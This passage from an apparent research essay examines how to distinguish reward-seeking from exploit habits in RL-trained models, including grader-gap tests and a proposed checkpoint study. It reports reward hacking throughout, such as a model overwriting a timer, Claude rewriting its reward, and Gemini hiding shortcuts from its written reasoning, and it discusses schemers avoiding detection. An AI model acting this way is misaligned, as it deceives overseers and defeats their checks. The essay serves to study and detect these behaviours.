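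A commenter replied that a model with long-term plans probably wouldn't fall for such an obvious trap, because following the hint would reveal its misalignment and developers could easily train the behavior away. A model that followed the hint would therefore unintentionally reveal something about its goals, which suggests that it has no goal beyond the score.

The researcher disagreed for several reasons. The model had not yet had safety training, so it had little reason to think that looking misaligned would have bad consequences for it. It often reasoned that nobody would catch it or that its developers wanted it to take the hint. Even a model with a hidden goal might correctly expect that a small hack wouldn't lead to retraining thorough enough to remove that goal. The researcher doubted, though, that this model could pursue a long-term plan coherently. The commenter still thought the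 hack would be a very bad idea for a coherent schemer.

This dispute matters a lot for safety but less for whether the model has one drive or many habits, because both interpretations assume the model was adapting its behavior to get reward. A more serious problem is that some of its reasoning was so convoluted that, according to the researcher, nobody could tell what it was thinking, even assuming the text was faithful.

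### Turner's objections and predictions

Turner has argued that we don't know how to reliably test why an AI acts as it does, because different motives can produce the same behavior. When a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what its training text says about AIs. It might also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

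He also argues that what people have seen in language models is almost purely specification gaming, which he distinguishes from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. A reader of his essay mentioned a model that was supposed to speed up a program but instead overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero.

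The grader gap answers part of Turner's objection, because it depends on what the model does, not what it writes. A model that uses the word "reward" loosely but doesn't act on beliefs about graders should show no gap. But the gap doesn't show whether the model wants reward for its own sake. A model that had learned from its training text to act like a reward-chasing AI would also show a gap, though it would count as a reward-seeker under the definition used here.

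Turner has published two predictions about reward optimizers. The first is that nobody will publish a credible demonstration of a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward over 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
- The behavior comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so.
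- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The second prediction is about a system that meets those conditions and also passes at least one of three further tests. The result could hold in a model that had never read about AI, it could persist after researchers removed the model's stereotypes about badly behaved AIs, or a credible analysis could show that reinforcement learning alone produced it.

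Neither prediction appears to have failed so far, because each of the closest results doesn't meet at least one of the first three conditions. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in order to complete the task. To get a supposed reward in the odd-number environment, it disregarded the user's request, but this was one very small task and the model didn't tamper with anything. Claude rewrote its own reward in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, but only in about one trial in 730.

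Turner's third condition makes his predictions narrower than the question here. A model that consulted its beliefs about the grader on every task and satisfied the grader each time would be a thorough reward-seeker. If it never tampered with the reward signal, it would not contradict either prediction.

### Silent reasoning and mixed motives

Researchers who rely on written reasoning can miss a drive that has stopped appearing there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 13, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google reported that shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Anyone who counted only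 the open discussions would have thought the problem had mostly gone away.

The grader gap can reveal silent reward-seeking, and so can steering a model away from its internal awareness of a grader. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that their method will keep working on more capable models, which might notice that someone has planted a belief in them.

Most models probably have mixed motives, and an average can hide the mixture. A gap of 40 points could come from a model that follows the grader completely in 40% of its attempts and acts from habit in the rest, or from a model that the grader influences moderately every time. Measuring the gap separately for each task and prompt would help, since a model that seeks reward only in certain contexts would show large gaps there and none elsewhere.

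A bundle of habits could also be large enough to pass any fixed set of tests. A model trained in thousands of environments might have one rule for the kind of loop the grader prefers, another for quotation marks and another for honesty. Researchers can make this explanation less plausible by inventing grader preferences that no training environment could have rewarded, such as naming variables after birds.

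Suppose a model with only habits is as likely to show a gap in one direction as in the other. The probability that ten independent invented preferences all produce gaps in the grader's favor is then

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.001$$

Real preferences wouldn't be fully independent, so this overstates the evidence. But if every habit in a bundle changes with the model's beliefs about the grader, including beliefs about things it never trained on, little distinguishes the bundle from a single drive.

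### What an overall cheating rate leaves out

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests of how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. In these tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 8.0% and 62.8%. These differences are large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model, but they can't show which models seek reward.

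If every scenario counts equally, a model could reach an 8.0% cheating rate either by cheating every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23, or by cheating in 8% of runs in every scenario. The first pattern looks more like a pair of habits, but a reward-seeker would also produce it if it believed that only two of the graders were easy to fool.

The lowest and highest rates are just as ambiguous. A rate of 0.8% could come from an honest model, from a model whose habits don't fit these scenarios, or from a reward-seeker that expects to be penalized for cheating. A rate of 62.8% could come from a general drive or from many well-practiced tricks.

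Running each scenario twice, with the same opportunity to cheat, would be more informative. In one version the model would believe that the grader rewards cheating, and in the other that it rewards honest work. A model that seeks reward should cheat much more in the first version, whereas one with fixed habits should cheat about equally in both.

### A set of tests for one training run

Developers could combine these ideas in a study of the coding agent:

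1. Save a checkpoint before reinforcement learning and others at regular intervals. Train a second agent in the same environments with the known exploits repaired.
2. At each checkpoint, measure the grader gap for newly invented preferences in programming, report writing and web research. Check that the copies recall the documents while they work.
3. Ask the agent for the report on the medical device under two unfamiliar graders. One gives the best score for an exploit, and the other for a plain admission that the evidence is inadequate.
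4. In one branch of the training, repair a single exploit and leave the rest. Record what happens to the others and how quickly the agent finds a replacement.
5. Suppress the internal direction that best predicts attention to the grader, and compare the effect with that of suppressing random directions. Check whether unrelated exploits decline together while the agent's programming ability stays the same.
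6. Record the agent's written reasoning throughout, but never reward or penalize it.

If the agent showed gaps in all three areas and admitted that the evidence was inadequate when that scored best, reward-seeking would be the best explanation. Separate habits don't predict the gaps, and a general willingness to cheat doesn't predict the admission. If the gaps appeared only in programming, the agent would have something narrower than reward-seeking. Finding no gap would count as evidence against reward-seeking only if the copies had clearly recalled the documents.

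The study would need fairly large samples. With 300 attempts from each copy and rates near 50%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for one gap and about 11 for a change in the gap between two checkpoints. Differences between training runs add more uncertainty. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning setup five times with slightly different documents, the rates varied by up to 6 points.

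The order of events would be evidence of how the drive formed. Gradual assembly would fit if exploits appeared first, then gaps in one area, then gaps in others, and only later written reasoning about the grader. The exploration argument would fit better if written reasoning about the grader came first and the gaps grew as it became more common. A large gap before reinforcement learning began would mean that the agent had acquired much of its sensitivity to graders in pretraining.
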